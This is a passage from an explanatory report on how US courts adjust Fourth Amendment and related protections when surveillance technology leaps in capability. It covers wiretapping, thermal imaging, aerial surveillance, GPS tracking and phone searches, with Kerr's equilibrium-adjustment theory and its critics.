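# How Legal Protections Change When a Technology's Capability Rises by Orders of Magnitude

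## Rights, legal tests and the problem of scale

The rights that Americans most often assert against their government come from the Bill of Rights, the ten constitutional amendments ratified in 1791. Courts now have to apply those amendments to machines that did not exist then. Most improvements in a machine raise no legal question. Problems arise with a capability jump, meaning a roughly tenfold or greater increase in what a technology can do, or an equal fall in what it costs to use. A judge then has to decide whether a rule that worked well enough for the old machine still makes sense for the new one.

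### Three amendments and how courts apply them

The main disputes of this kind have arisen under three of the ten amendments. The First bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech or of the press, and also covers religion, assembly and petitions. The Second protects the right to keep and bear arms, which the Supreme Court in 2008 read as a right of individuals, whether or not they serve in a militia. The Fourth forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". All three restrain only governments, so a private company that deletes a post or keeps guns out of its shop does not violate them. They originally restrained only the federal government, but the Supreme Court later extended each of them to the states, the Second not until 2010.

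Fourth Amendment law depends on the word "search", whose legal meaning differs from the everyday one. For a long time it meant a physical trespass on somebody's property. Since 1967 it has also meant an intrusion on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Justice Elena Kagan reviewed both meanings in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a Supreme Court case about phone location records. If the police conduct a search, they generally need a warrant first, with exceptions chiefly for emergencies. A warrant is an order from a judge or magistrate with no stake in the investigation, who may issue it only if the police show probable cause (good reason to expect evidence of a crime) and specify what they will search. When officers skip a warrant they needed, a judge may keep the evidence out of the trial. If what they did was not a search, the Amendment does not apply, and they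 need neither a warrant nor a reason.

The argument in speech cases is usually over the level of scrutiny, which is how hard a court should press the government to justify a law. Under strict scrutiny, the hardest test, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and few laws pass. Under intermediate scrutiny, the interest need only be important and the law may fit it more loosely. Under rational-basis review, the easiest test, almost any sensible reason is enough. The level depends mostly on the kind of law. A city that bans posters criticizing the mayor faces strict scrutiny, while a city that bans loudspeakers after ten at night, whatever people say through them, faces intermediate scrutiny. The choice of level often decides the case. In 2022 the Supreme Court told judges to stop using levels of scrutiny for gun laws and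 to ask instead whether a law fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms.

Precedent binds judges. When the Supreme Court decides what an amendment means, every other court in the country must apply that reading to later cases with similar facts. One level down, each federal appeals court binds the trial courts in its region, and the appeals courts can disagree with one another until the Supreme Court steps in. The Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions but seldom does. More often it "distinguishes" an old case by finding a difference in the facts that justifies a different result, and new technology often creates such differences. In 1983 the Court let police use a radio beeper to help them tail a car, but said that more sweeping surveillance might call for different principles. In 2012, 2018 and 2026 the justices considered stronger tracking tools, and each time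 the beeper case did not determine the result.

### Following one car and following every car

A police officer may follow a car on a public road without a warrant because anyone on the street can see where it goes. The same reasoning allows a second officer to follow a second car, which raises the question of whether the police may follow every car in the city, all day, for years.

For most of history nobody had to decide whether police could track people on a large scale, because it was too expensive. If two officers at a time follow a car around the clock for four weeks, the job takes 1,344 officer-hours. Following a thousand cars takes about 1.3 million, or the full-time work of some 8,400 officers for those four weeks. A tracking device that reports its own position does the same job for the price of the device and a data connection. In *Chatrie* the Supreme Court repeated an observation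 from its earlier cases that long pursuit of a suspect used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". The expense limited such pursuits much as a law would have, although no statute or court had ever imposed such a limit.

The old rule can now be read in two ways. It may have been about the act of watching a public road, in which case an innocent act remains innocent even when repeated a million times. Or people may have accepted the rule only because officers could use it so sparingly, in which case it loses its justification once that constraint is gone. Courts can't tell from precedent alone which reading is right, because both gave the same answer in every case before the technology changed. The same difficulty arises wherever a right developed alongside a practical limit, such as the cost of a printing press or the time it took to reload a gun.

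### Smooth and stepwise rules

It helps to be precise about what it would mean for the law to change gradually. Adam Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, separates two ways in which a legal outcome can depend on a fact. A smooth rule behaves like a dimmer switch: change the fact a little and the outcome changes a little. A stepwise rule (Kolber's word is "bumpy") behaves like an ordinary light switch, where movement does nothing until a certain point and then does everything. His example is a speeding fine. One version charges $10 for each mile per hour over the limit and the other charges a flat $100. With a limit of 60, they work out like this:

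| Speed (mph) | $10 for each mph over | Flat $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | $0 | $0 |
| 61 | $10 | $100 |
| 70 | $100 | $100 |
| 80 | $200 | $100 |

Criminal law has many examples of the second kind. Some states add to the sentence of anyone who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school, and in Arkansas the addition can be ten years. A dealer 100 feet from a school gets the same addition as one 900 feet away, while a dealer 1,001 feet away gets none.

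Kolber (2021) points out in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that stepwise rules increase the harm from drawing a line in the wrong place. Suppose the right speed limit for a road is 60 mph and the town sets it at 58. If the fine is $10 for each mph over the limit, speeders pay at most $20 too much. If the fine is a flat $100, a driver doing 59 owes $100 instead of nothing.

This distinction is separate from the one between clear and vague rules, though people often confuse the two. "No driving above sixty" is clear and "no driving at an unsafe speed" is vague, but a legislature could attach a flat fine or a sliding one to either. The Fourth Amendment's "reasonable expectation of privacy" test is very vague, which makes it hard to predict where the line falls but doesn't make the consequences of crossing it less severe.

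Kolber also cautions that a rule can look stepwise only because the observer has picked the wrong input. Suppose two drivers are equally drunk, but one gets home safely and the other kills a skateboarder. If the input is recklessness, the second driver's heavier punishment looks like a sudden jump. If the input also includes the harm done, the punishment looks proportionate. Anyone who claims that the law on some technology jumped therefore has to say which input they are using, because a legal test's measured quantity, the fact that decides its outcome, may not be what engineers have been improving.

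Smoothness can also be present or absent at three different places, and arguments about whether law "keeps pace" tend to run them together.

The result of a single constitutional case is nearly always all-or-nothing. Before *Chatrie* reached the Supreme Court, fourteen judges of a federal appeals court split seven to seven on whether the police had carried out a search, but there was no legal category between a search and no search.

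Whether scale matters also depends on the test the court applies. A judge who weighs the government's interest against the burden on a speaker is comparing matters of degree, even though the ruling is a yes or a no. Other tests don't depend on degree. In *Chatrie*, the government argued that two hours of a person's phone-location records was too little to count as a search. The Supreme Court refused to set any such allowance, asking whether the line would then fall at two hours, six hours, a day or six days. It compared obtaining a few hours of records to an officer opening a front door a crack and seeing only the rug, which is still a search. In effect, the majority treated obtaining any amount of these records as a search, so the number of hours did not matter.

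The third place is the line of court decisions over decades. Many yes-or-no rulings, each moving the boundary slightly, can add up to a gradual trend, or one ruling can move the boundary a long way at once. The result of a single case doesn't show which has happened.

### Kerr's theory of adjustment

Orin Kerr's *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011) gives the best-known account of what judges do when a tool changes the effect of an old rule. Kerr begins with an imaginary "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor the police have any tools, such as cars, guns, mail, telephones or fingerprint files. Officers may watch people in public and walk up to them with questions, but they need probable cause to arrest someone and ordinarily a warrant to break into a home. These are roughly the rules that courts have applied since the founding. They give the police enough power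 to solve many crimes but limit it enough to check abuse. Kerr claims only that this balance is stable, not that it is ideal.

New tools can shift the balance of power between police and criminals even when the law stays the same. A flashlight shows officers what darkness used to hide, so the police gain power. A telephone lets conspirators talk without meeting on a street where an officer might see them, so the police lose some. According to Kerr, judges respond by changing the rules to restore the old balance. They tighten protection when technology has strengthened the police and loosen it when technology has strengthened criminals. He calls this equilibrium-adjustment, and compares judges to drivers who hold a steady speed through mountains by pressing the gas uphill and easing off on the way down.

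Kerr thinks judges react only to large changes. The flashlight never prompted an adjustment. In 1927 and again in 1983, the Supreme Court held that shining a light into a dark space is not a search. Kerr also says that judges try to restore the balance, often by instinct, but he leaves open whether they succeed.

Adjustment can mean less protection, as it did with the automobile. Before cars, smugglers moved goods in sacks or wagons, slowly and more or less in the open. By the end of the 1920s about 80 percent of American families owned a car. Cars were fast, could be locked and looked alike, since the Ford Model T made up 61 percent of new sales in 1921. Prohibition had also created a huge contraband trade for federal agents to pursue. Michigan's highest court warned in 1922 of a machine built for "silent approach and swift escape". In 1924 a federal appeals court let agents search a car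 without a warrant if they had definite information that there was liquor inside. The Supreme Court agreed the next year in *Carroll v. United States*. Since then, officers with probable cause to think that a car holds contraband or evidence have been able to search it without the warrant they would ordinarily need to search a house.

Chief Justice William Howard Taft's opinion in *Carroll* gave a historical reason, that officers had always searched ships without warrants and a car is like a ship. Kerr argues that the real reason was balance. The government explicitly argued in its brief that the automobile had disturbed a "proper balance" between public authority and personal liberty, and Taft complained in a private letter of 1923 that "we haven't as yet neutralized its effect". This is good evidence of Taft's reasons but weaker evidence of those of the justices who joined him. Prohibition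 also makes the reasons harder to identify, because judges in those years worried about liquor as much as about cars. If alcohol had been legal, cars alone might not have changed the warrant requirement.

### Slobogin's objection

In *An Original Take on Originalism* (2011), Christopher Slobogin found the theory elegant but mostly wrong as a description of court decisions. He argued that some decisions give people more privacy than they had in Year Zero, while others give the police more power. In 2001 the Supreme Court required a warrant for pointing a heat sensor at a house. In colonial times, however, anyone on the road could have guessed which rooms were warm by looking at the smoke, so restoring the old balance should have meant requiring no warrant. The Court gave the police more power in the 1970s, when it held that people have no Fourth Amendment protection in their bank records or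 the phone numbers they dial. Those two cases established the third-party doctrine, under which a person loses protection for information voluntarily given to someone else.

Kerr defended the phone-number decision by arguing that an officer on the beat could once see who met whom, so a list of dialed numbers only restores information that the telephone had hidden. Slobogin answered that a machine can log every number a person ever dials, which eighteenth-century investigators could have matched only with superhuman powers or by working in the hundreds. Kerr's comparison is fair for a single call but not for a record of every call, and the same problem arose with the car on the public road.

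Slobogin's deeper complaint was that Kerr's theory is "originalism in disguise". Originalists hold that the Constitution means what it meant when the country adopted it, and Slobogin thought Kerr's theory had the usual difficulties of that view. Historians know little about how officers treated carts and carriages. The founders had nothing like drug tests in schools or checkpoints at airports. And people's sense of what deserves protection has changed since 1791, partly because they have seen modern police states.

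Kerr's reply, *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment*, is convincing on originalism. He says the baseline is whatever period came just before the new technology, not necessarily the founding. When the Court first treated bugging a phone booth as a search, in 1967, the originalist on the bench, Justice Hugo Black, dissented. In the GPS-tracking case of 2012, one opinion used 1791 as its baseline, while two others used the time before computers or the digital age. Kerr conceded Slobogin's other charge, that the theory often fits either result. Judges can choose different baselines and adjust by different amounts, and he thinks no one should expect a theory to do more than frame the argument.

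*Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's 2025 book *The Digital Fourth Amendment*, describes his account as "virtually unfalsifiable" because it counts a ruling as support whether the court extends an old rule to a new tool by analogy or adjusts by writing a new one. The review's best example is the Supreme Court's 2018 decision protecting phone-location records, which Kerr presents as a model of adjustment but still believes was wrong.

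Kerr now calls equilibrium-adjustment the Supreme Court's "adopted methodology", according to *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, Stanford Law School's profile of the book. *Chatrie* partly supports him. In that case, Kagan wrote that the Supreme Court has tried, as new surveillance tools appear, to preserve the privacy that existed "when the Fourth Amendment was adopted". This is Kerr's method with the amendment's adoption as the baseline, which Slobogin said had been its baseline all along.

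Kerr's theory is most useful for predicting the direction of change. If a tool greatly strengthens the police, legal protection should rise, or at worst stay the same until a court acts. The theory doesn't predict when the adjustment will come or how large it will be. Kerr developed it only for the Fourth Amendment, so whether something similar happens with guns or speech is a separate question.

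### Four questions to ask of any case

Direction, size and timing can only be compared across technologies if the same facts are on the table each time. Four questions bring them out:

1. What rose, and by how much?
2. Which quantity did the legal test measure?
3. Did the law move gradually, or at one decision?
4. How long did it take?

The automobile shows why none of them can stand in for the others. Cars became faster, better for concealing things and, above all, more common, going from a curiosity around 1900 to something four families in five owned by 1930. The *Carroll* test takes none of these changes into account. It depends on whether the thing searched is a vehicle and whether the police have probable cause, so a battered truck gets the same treatment as a racing car, and further improvements in cars could not by themselves change the outcome. The law changed in one step in 1925,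 after about three years of similar rulings in lower courts. It then extended gradually, reaching sealed containers inside the car in 1982 and passengers' belongings in 1999.

The response lag, meaning the years between a capability coming into use and the decision that changes the law on it, depends on the starting date chosen. For cars, it was about twenty-five years measured from the first cars, but five or less measured from the decade when most families bought one. Kerr thinks a court that rules before a technology has stabilized is likely to get the balance wrong, so he would not consider even the longer lag a failure.

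## Wiretaps and thermal imagers

Automobiles mostly helped smugglers, but telephones helped both smugglers and the police, because an agent could tap a line and hear every word. In 1928 the Supreme Court decided that wiretapping was not a search, and it did not overturn that decision until 1967.

### The taps in Seattle

Roy Olmstead, the defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), ran a liquor smuggling business with at least fifty employees, two seagoing ships and sales of more than $2 million a year. Customers phoned their orders to a central office in Seattle. Federal agents hired a lineman to tap eight telephones. The taps were in the basement of the office building and in the streets near the conspirators' houses, so nobody trespassed on the defendants' property. The agents listened for nearly five months, and their notes filled 775 typewritten pages.

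Chief Justice Taft, writing for five of the nine justices, found no search. The Fourth Amendment lists persons, houses, papers and effects, which Taft took to mean material things, and the agents had only listened, without entering a house or taking anything. Taft compared the wires to the highways they ran beside, and thought that anyone who installs a telephone means to send their voice out of the house. He considered sealed letters different because the government carried the mail and promised to protect it. He added that Congress could pass a law to protect the secrecy of phone calls.

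This test depended only on physical entry, so five months of listening on eight lines counted the same as five minutes on one. No improvement in wiretapping could have changed the result.

Justice Louis Brandeis, in dissent, thought that the drafters had written about breaking and entering because force was the only method governments had in 1791. He expected "the progress of science" to supply others, including ways to reproduce a person's papers in court without taking them out of the drawer. He saw no real difference between opening a letter and tapping a call, except that a tap is worse because it also catches everyone who phones the suspect. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected that wiretapping was a crime in Washington State, and he did not want the government to profit from crimes by its own officers.

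Brandeis's opinion has aged better than Taft's, but Taft's was less odd in 1928 than it looks now. Kerr notes that Olmstead was the first reported criminal case in which federal agents had tapped telephones. In 1920 only about a third of homes had a phone, and most of those shared a line with other families. People used the phone mainly for business and emergencies.

### The booth in Los Angeles

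The U.S. Supreme Court's *Katz v. United States* (1967) concerned a gambler who phoned bets from a public booth in Los Angeles to Miami and Boston. FBI agents recorded him with a microphone attached to the outside of the booth. Because they had not penetrated the booth, this was not a search under *Olmstead*. Justice Potter Stewart's majority opinion rejected that reasoning and reversed the conviction. He wrote that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places", and that a caller who shuts the door and pays the toll may assume that nobody is broadcasting the conversation. The government objected that the caller was visible because the booth was partly glass, but Stewart answered that he had wanted to keep out "the uninvited ear", not the eye.

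The agents recorded only while Katz was in the booth, and Stewart said a judge could have approved what they did. The Court still held the search unconstitutional because the agents had set those limits themselves.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, in a separate opinion, supplied the test that courts later adopted. It requires that the person actually expected privacy and that society is prepared to call that expectation reasonable. The older trespass test survived alongside it, and the Court revived it in the GPS-tracking case of 2012. The trespass test is easy to apply, but it doesn't cover a machine that works from across the street. Harlan's test can apply to any machine, but it requires judges to decide what society expects, which may depend on how used to such machines people have become.

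The change between 1928 and 1967 had more to do with how people used the telephone than with the listening equipment, since an eavesdropper heard much the same thing in both years. Stewart gave this one sentence, about the "vital role" of the public telephone in private communication. Kerr builds on it, explaining that calls had replaced private meetings, so listening to a call had become the equivalent of breaking into a house to overhear a meeting. The precedents had also changed. By 1961 the Court had accepted that the Amendment covers recorded speech, so Taft's point about material things no longer held.

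Callers had some protection from wiretapping under a statute thirty years before they had it under the Constitution. Congress took up Taft's suggestion in the Communications Act of 1934, and in 1937 the Court read that statute as keeping wiretap evidence out of federal trials. Legal protection therefore grew more gradually than the constitutional cases alone suggest, where the change came all at once in *Katz* after thirty-nine years.

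### A few minutes outside a triplex

At 3:20 in the morning on January 16, 1992, William Elliott, an Interior Department agent, and a colleague scanned a row of three joined homes in Florence, Oregon, with a thermal imager. Elliott suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in one of them under high-intensity lamps, which give off a lot of heat. The imager, an Agema Thermovision 210, detects the infrared radiation that nearly every object emits and turns it into a picture in which hot things are white and cool things are black. They worked from a car, on the streets in front of and behind the homes, and finished in a few minutes.

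The thermal scan showed that the garage roof and one side wall were hotter than the rest of Kyllo's home and much warmer than the neighbors' homes. It showed no people or activity, and the imager could not penetrate walls or windows. An expert for Kyllo questioned whether the scan was accurate even about the outside of the house. At the default settings, the pictures showed little more than the outline of the house, and the walls and roof looked hot only after someone had turned up the gain and contrast. A magistrate issued a warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and utility bills, and agents found more than 100 marijuana plants.

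When *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) reached the U.S. Supreme Court, every federal appeals court with a standing decision on thermal imagers had ruled that using one was not a search. The Supreme Court rejected that view by five votes to four, and the split did not follow the usual ideological lines. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the majority opinion, joined by Justices Souter, Thomas, Ginsburg and Breyer. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justices O'Connor and Kennedy.

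Under Scalia's rule, police conduct a search when they use sense-enhancing technology to learn anything about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by physically entering, "at least where" the technology is "not in general public use". The justices sent Kyllo's case back to a lower court to decide whether the tips and utility bills alone could have justified the warrant.

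### Why a crude machine got a strict rule

The government made two arguments that this scan was too weak to count as a search. One was that the imager measured only heat on the outside of the house. Scalia replied that a powerful directional microphone likewise picks up only sound that has left the house, and a satellite only light that has left it. The microphone in *Katz* had also picked up sound waves on the outside of the booth.

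The government also argued that the scan had revealed nothing intimate. Scalia answered that inside a home "all details are intimate details," and the Court returned in *Chatrie* to his example of the rug on the vestibule floor. His practical argument is stronger. A more powerful machine doesn't necessarily detect more intimate details. The crude Agema might reveal the hour at which the lady of the house takes her nightly sauna, while a far better device might find only that someone left a closet light on. Courts therefore could not protect intimate details just by limiting a device's resolution, for example by allowing through-the-wall devices that identify nothing smaller than 36 inches by 36. They would have to decide which household activities are intimate, and an officer could not know before using the machine whether it would detect one of them.

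Scalia also considered devices that police were not yet using regularly. A Justice Department program was advertising research on a radar system and a handheld ultrasound device, both for seeing through walls, and on a "Radar Flashlight" to detect people behind interior walls. He said that the rule had to take account of such systems. In this report's terms, the majority put the threshold at zero. Any information from inside the home is enough, so improving the image from a blurry patch of heat to a clear moving picture would not change the legal result. The response lag for the imager was about nine years from Elliott's scan, while for the radar flashlight the Court tried to settle the question in advance.

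Stevens thought this was the wrong way to decide a case. He distinguished "through-the-wall" surveillance, which gives officers direct access to a private space, from "off-the-wall" observation of what has already left it. Heat escapes from a house as cooking smells do, and nobody would call it a search if a neighbor noticed snow melting faster on one roof. In Stevens's view, Elliott had not conducted a search by looking at a warm wall and drawing a conclusion from it. Under the majority's rule, Stevens wrote, an officer whose infrared camera showed a man carrying a pizza into a house at night would have searched the house by concluding that someone inside likes pizza.

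Stevens would have counted the use of a device as a search only if it gave police the "functional equivalent of actual presence" in the room. He also objected that Scalia's rule protected only homes, when offices and phone booths deserve protection from such devices too.

Stevens described this scan more accurately than Scalia did, but Stevens's test would have worked badly as imagers improved. They would have stayed legal until a judge decided that the picture was as good as being there, and even the best of them would still have measured heat coming off the wall. Kerr reads the disagreement as narrow, since both sides worried about technology eroding privacy and differed on whether this device was the start of a large shift. His own advice to wait until a technology settles down fits better with the dissent, which warned against "prematurely devised constitutional constraints".

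### The view from above

The idea behind the phrase about public use had appeared earlier, in *California v. Ciraolo* (1986). Police had a tip about marijuana in a backyard behind a six-foot outer fence and a ten-foot inner one. Unable to see in, they flew over at 1,000 feet and spotted the plants with the naked eye. The Court held that this was not a search, even assuming that the yard counted as part of the home, because private and commercial flights were routine and anyone flying over could have looked down. Justice Lewis Powell objected that people who build a fence do not expose their yard to the public by failing to put a roof on it.

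In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), the police used a helicopter at 400 feet to look through openings in a greenhouse roof, and again the Court found no search. Only four justices relied on the fact that a helicopter could lawfully fly at that height. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, gave more weight to whether members of the public regularly flew there.

In these decisions, courts consider how much access the public has to the place where the officer stands or hovers. Aviation became common, so people lost some privacy in their yards. This is hard to reconcile with equilibrium-adjustment, under which courts should have tightened protection against a new police tool. Kerr answers that the innovation was the fence, which criminals used as a countermeasure, and that letting police fly over it restored what they could see before. His answer works only if fences were unusual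 in the baseline period, and he admits that historical evidence on them is scarce.

In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Court allowed the government to photograph an industrial plant with a precision mapping camera from as high as 12,000 feet, partly because the camera was an ordinary commercial one and partly because the plant was not next to a home. *Kyllo* did not overrule any of the three decisions. When Stevens attacked the public-use condition, Scalia replied that his quarrel was with *Ciraolo*, and that the Court need not reconsider the condition because thermal imaging was plainly not "routine".

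### When everyone owns one

Stevens called the condition "somewhat perverse" because the protection would lapse as more people owned an intrusive device, even though the threat to privacy would be growing. He doubted that imagers were rare even in 2001. According to the record, manufacturers had made close to a thousand units of the model used in *Kyllo*, 4,000 to 5,000 of its predecessor and 5,000 to 6,000 of a competing product, and anyone could rent one by calling a toll-free number.

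Thermal cameras have become much cheaper since then. Models that plug into a phone sell for a few hundred dollars, and plumbers, electricians and homeowners use them to look for leaks and bad wiring. If public use ends protection, a home keeps full protection against the device until a judge decides that enough people own one, and then loses all of it. The Second Amendment's common-use test also counts owners, but under that test wider ownership strengthens the right.

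No one knows how common a technology must be to count as in "general public use," which can let police use it without a warrant. In 2010 a California appeals court decided that police could use night-vision goggles without a warrant because shoppers could buy them online and in sporting goods stores (quoted in a blog post by Dissent, 2010, *Use of Night-Vision Goggles Not A Fourth Amendment Search*). In 2018 a federal appeals court in Chicago found that smart electricity meters were not yet common enough to qualify, but said that even an extremely invasive technology could escape the warrant requirement once it was in general public use.

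The fullest recent argument on whether using a common technology counts as a search is in Judge Jeffrey Meyer's ruling in *United States of America v. Christopher Poller* (2023). In 2022, police in Waterbury, Connecticut, held an iPhone up to the heavily tinted windows of Poller's parked Acura, and the camera showed two guns inside. "All phones do that?" one detective asked. Meyer held that using a technology in general public use is not by itself a search, and that it did not matter that many people would be surprised to learn what their phones can do.

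Meyer noted that Slobogin had found three possible meanings in "general public use": that the public can get the device, that the public often uses it, or that the public uses it for the same purpose as the police. A phone's thermal camera easily meets the first definition and perhaps the second, but probably not the third, since few people buy one to scan other people's homes.

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the same result for different reasons in *United States v. Poller* (2025). It reasoned that cars get less protection than homes, that *Kyllo* generally does not apply to cars, and that a detective had also seen the guns by cupping his hands against the glare. In a footnote, the judges doubted Meyer's reading. They noted that *Kyllo*'s phrase "at least where" leaves open whether using a common device can also be a search, and that the minimum privacy Scalia wanted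 to preserve in the home could hardly survive if police could use any popular gadget against it.

They also listed questions that courts would have to settle to apply a public-use rule. One is how broadly to define the technology. In a 2013 case about a drug-sniffing dog on a porch, Justice Kagan thought that the public did not generally use trained detection dogs, while Justice Samuel Alito pointed out that dogs had been everywhere in 1791. Another is who counts as the public, since Meyer had suggested at a hearing that car thieves do. The court did not need to rely on public use, so the footnote is not a holding. Still, it is a clear sign that judges may not let homes lose protection just because a device sells well.

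Prosecutors seem to have noticed the risk that protection will shrink as a technology becomes common. According to *Electronic Surveillance*, a manual on California practice from the Alameda County District Attorney's Office, the prevalent view is that officers need a warrant unless the technology is in general public use and shows only what they could have seen, less clearly, from a plausible vantage point. A thermal camera would fail the second condition however many people owned one.

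State courts can read their own constitutions as more protective than the federal one, and two have recently done so for cameras in aircraft. Troopers in Alaska photographed a man's property from a small plane with a zoom lens. The state pointed out that small planes are common there and that anyone can buy such a lens, according to the digital-rights group EFF. In *State v. McKelvey* (2024), the Alaska Supreme Court still required a warrant. None of the five justices dissented, and one of them, Peter Maassen, would have required a warrant for any targeted aerial surveillance of a home, with or without a zoom lens, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court bars police zoom lens aerial photos of residents lawns*.

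In *State v. Nakhiengchahn* (2025), a police sergeant flying at nearly 5,000 feet had used a mounted camera to see details inside a woman's private structures that the naked eye could not make out. The Oregon Court of Appeals required a warrant but described its ruling as narrow, according to the West Linn Tidings' *Oregon police erred in use of aerial surveillance camera for marijuana bust* (2025). Oregon officers may still fly over at 500 feet and look with the naked eye. The ruling depends on the gap between what the eye and the camera can see, which widens as cameras improve, so its protection holds up better than one that depends on how widely a device is sold.

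Drones will test both approaches, since they are cheap, popular and able to hover. Federal rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet, the height of the helicopter in *Riley*. A Michigan township repeatedly flew drones over a couple's land to collect evidence for a civil case against them. In 2024 the state's supreme court declined to decide whether that was a search and held that the township could use the evidence either way, according to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan Supreme Court Creates Giant Loophole for Warrantless Surveillance* (2024), a statement by the couple's lawyers. Criminal Legal News' *Modern Drone Surveillance* describes another suit, in which a homeowner argued that *Kyllo* had clearly established a right to be free of warrantless drone surveillance. The federal judge rejected the argument and dismissed the case.

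## Location tracking and phone searches

A tracking device mostly gives police information about the street, where anyone may look, whereas a thermal imager gives them information about the inside of a house. Between the 1983 beeper case and *Chatrie* in 2026, the justices repeatedly considered how much information is too much and gave several different answers.

### One trip to Wisconsin

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), Minnesota officers suspected a man of buying chemicals to make illegal drugs. With the seller's consent, they hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a five-gallon drum of chloroform, and they followed the drum by car after he bought it. When the driver tried to evade them, they lost sight of him and then lost the signal. About an hour later, a helicopter picked up the signal again at a cabin near Shell Lake, Wisconsin. The officers watched the cabin for three days,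 got a warrant and found a drug laboratory.

All nine justices agreed that following the signal was not a search. A driver on public roads shows everybody where he is going, and the beeper told the officers only what they could have seen by keeping up with him. Knotts objected that this reasoning would allow round-the-clock surveillance of anyone in the country. Justice William Rehnquist replied that if "dragnet type law enforcement practices" ever arrived, there would be time enough to ask whether different principles applied. He could leave that question open because a beeper only gave off a signal for nearby officers to follow, so tracking each car still required a crew.

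In *United States v. Karo* (1984), agents used a beeper to check whether a can of ether was inside a private house, and the Court held that this was a search. The equipment was much the same as in *Knotts*, but the result differed because the signal came from inside a home.

### Four weeks in a Jeep

GPS trackers let police follow a car without a surveillance crew. In 2005 federal agents suspected Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner in Washington, D.C., of dealing cocaine, and attached a tracker to the underside of a Jeep he drove. They had a warrant, but they attached the device a day after the warrant expired and outside the district it covered. For 28 days the tracker reported the Jeep's position to within 50 to 100 feet, producing more than 2,000 pages of data.

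A federal appeals court threw out Jones's conviction in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), named after another defendant. Judge Douglas Ginsburg held that *Knotts* covered a single trip and did not settle what happens when police record every trip for a month. He reasoned that somebody may see each trip, but the chance that one stranger would see all of them is practically zero. A month of trips also reveals things that no single trip does. For example, a woman's visit to a gynecologist, which reveals little by itself, suggests that she is pregnant if she goes to a baby-supply store a few weeks later.

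Under the mosaic theory, police acts that are lawful one by one can together become a search. The name comes from national security cases, in which the government argued that documents harmless on their own could together reveal a secret. Judges had usually considered one police act at a time, such as opening a door or installing a microphone, and asked whether it was a search. Under the mosaic theory, police gather information gradually, but the legal result still changes all at once, at a point no one has set in advance.

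In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices agreed that the agents had carried out a search, but not on why. Justice Scalia, writing for five of them, relied on trespass, because the agents had physically put a device on a man's vehicle to get information. On that reasoning, tracking the vehicle for 28 minutes would have been as much of a search as tracking it for 28 days. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Ginsburg, Breyer and Kagan, thought this missed the point, because police could have learned just as much without touching the car if they had switched on a tracker that the manufacturer had already built into it.

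Alito looked instead at duration. He thought people accept short-term monitoring on public streets but do not expect police to record a driver's every movement for weeks, at least in investigations of most crimes. He did not set an exact limit but wrote that "the line was surely crossed before the 4-week mark". Scalia asked what judges should do about two days of tracking a suspected seller of stolen electronics, or six months of tracking a suspected terrorist. Justice Sonia Sotomayor supplied the fifth vote for Scalia's opinion but shared Alito's worry about long-term tracking, and added that even short-term tracking can be revealing. Five justices were therefore troubled by the length of the tracking, although the holding did not depend on it.

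Kerr attacked the mosaic theory in an article that year, arguing that no one could say when separate observations add up to a search. An officer on the fifth day of tracking can't tell whether he is still within the law. If the sixth day goes too far, the first five become part of an illegal search, even though each was lawful when it happened. Judges would also have to decide which observations to count together, for example whether a day of GPS data adds to a week of camera footage, and whether the count starts again after a pause. Kerr accepted that the theory was an attempt at equilibrium-adjustment, but he wanted courts to keep judging each act separately.

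This is a strong objection to the theory as a rule for police officers, but a weaker one to the idea behind it, because a month of someone's movements reveals more than thirty strangers would each learn from seeing a single day.

### What fits in a pocket

Two years later, in *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court dealt with quantity in a different setting, the search of an arrested person. Police may search a lawfully arrested person and the contents of his pockets without a warrant, because he might be carrying a weapon or might destroy evidence. In 1973 the Court applied this rule to a crumpled cigarette pack that turned out to hold heroin. In *Riley*, San Diego police stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration, arrested him over guns hidden in the car, and searched his smartphone, where they found photographs that helped tie him to a shooting.

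The government argued that searching a phone was materially the same as searching a wallet. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that this was like saying "a ride on horseback is materially indistinguishable from a flight to the moon". The best-selling smartphone at the time had 16 gigabytes of storage, enough for millions of pages of text or thousands of pictures. Before such phones, a person would have needed a trunk to carry every letter, photograph and book they owned, and the police generally need a warrant to search a trunk. All nine justices agreed that the police also generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone.

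*Riley* is the Court's clearest statement that a large enough increase in quantity can put a thing into a different legal category. The Court reasoned from how much phones hold, but its rule depends only on whether the object is a phone. The Court gave identical protection in the same opinion to a second man, whose flip phone held far less than Riley's. It also rejected a compromise offered by the government, which would have let officers search any phone data with a pre-digital equivalent, such as photographs, since people used to carry those in wallets. Roberts answered that a couple of snapshots in a wallet do not justify a search of thousands of photos on a phone.

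### Seven days of records

Each time a phone connects to a cell tower, the carrier records the time and the tower, and investigators can use these records to work out roughly where the phone was. FBI agents investigating a string of robberies of Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores obtained Timothy Carpenter's records under a statute that required only reasonable grounds to think they were relevant. One carrier handed over 127 days of records with 12,898 location points, or about 101 a day.

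The obvious obstacle for Carpenter was the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court reasoned that a customer who gives checks and deposit slips to a bank takes the risk that the bank will pass them on. It applied the same reasoning to dialed phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A phone company holds location records much as a bank holds deposit slips.

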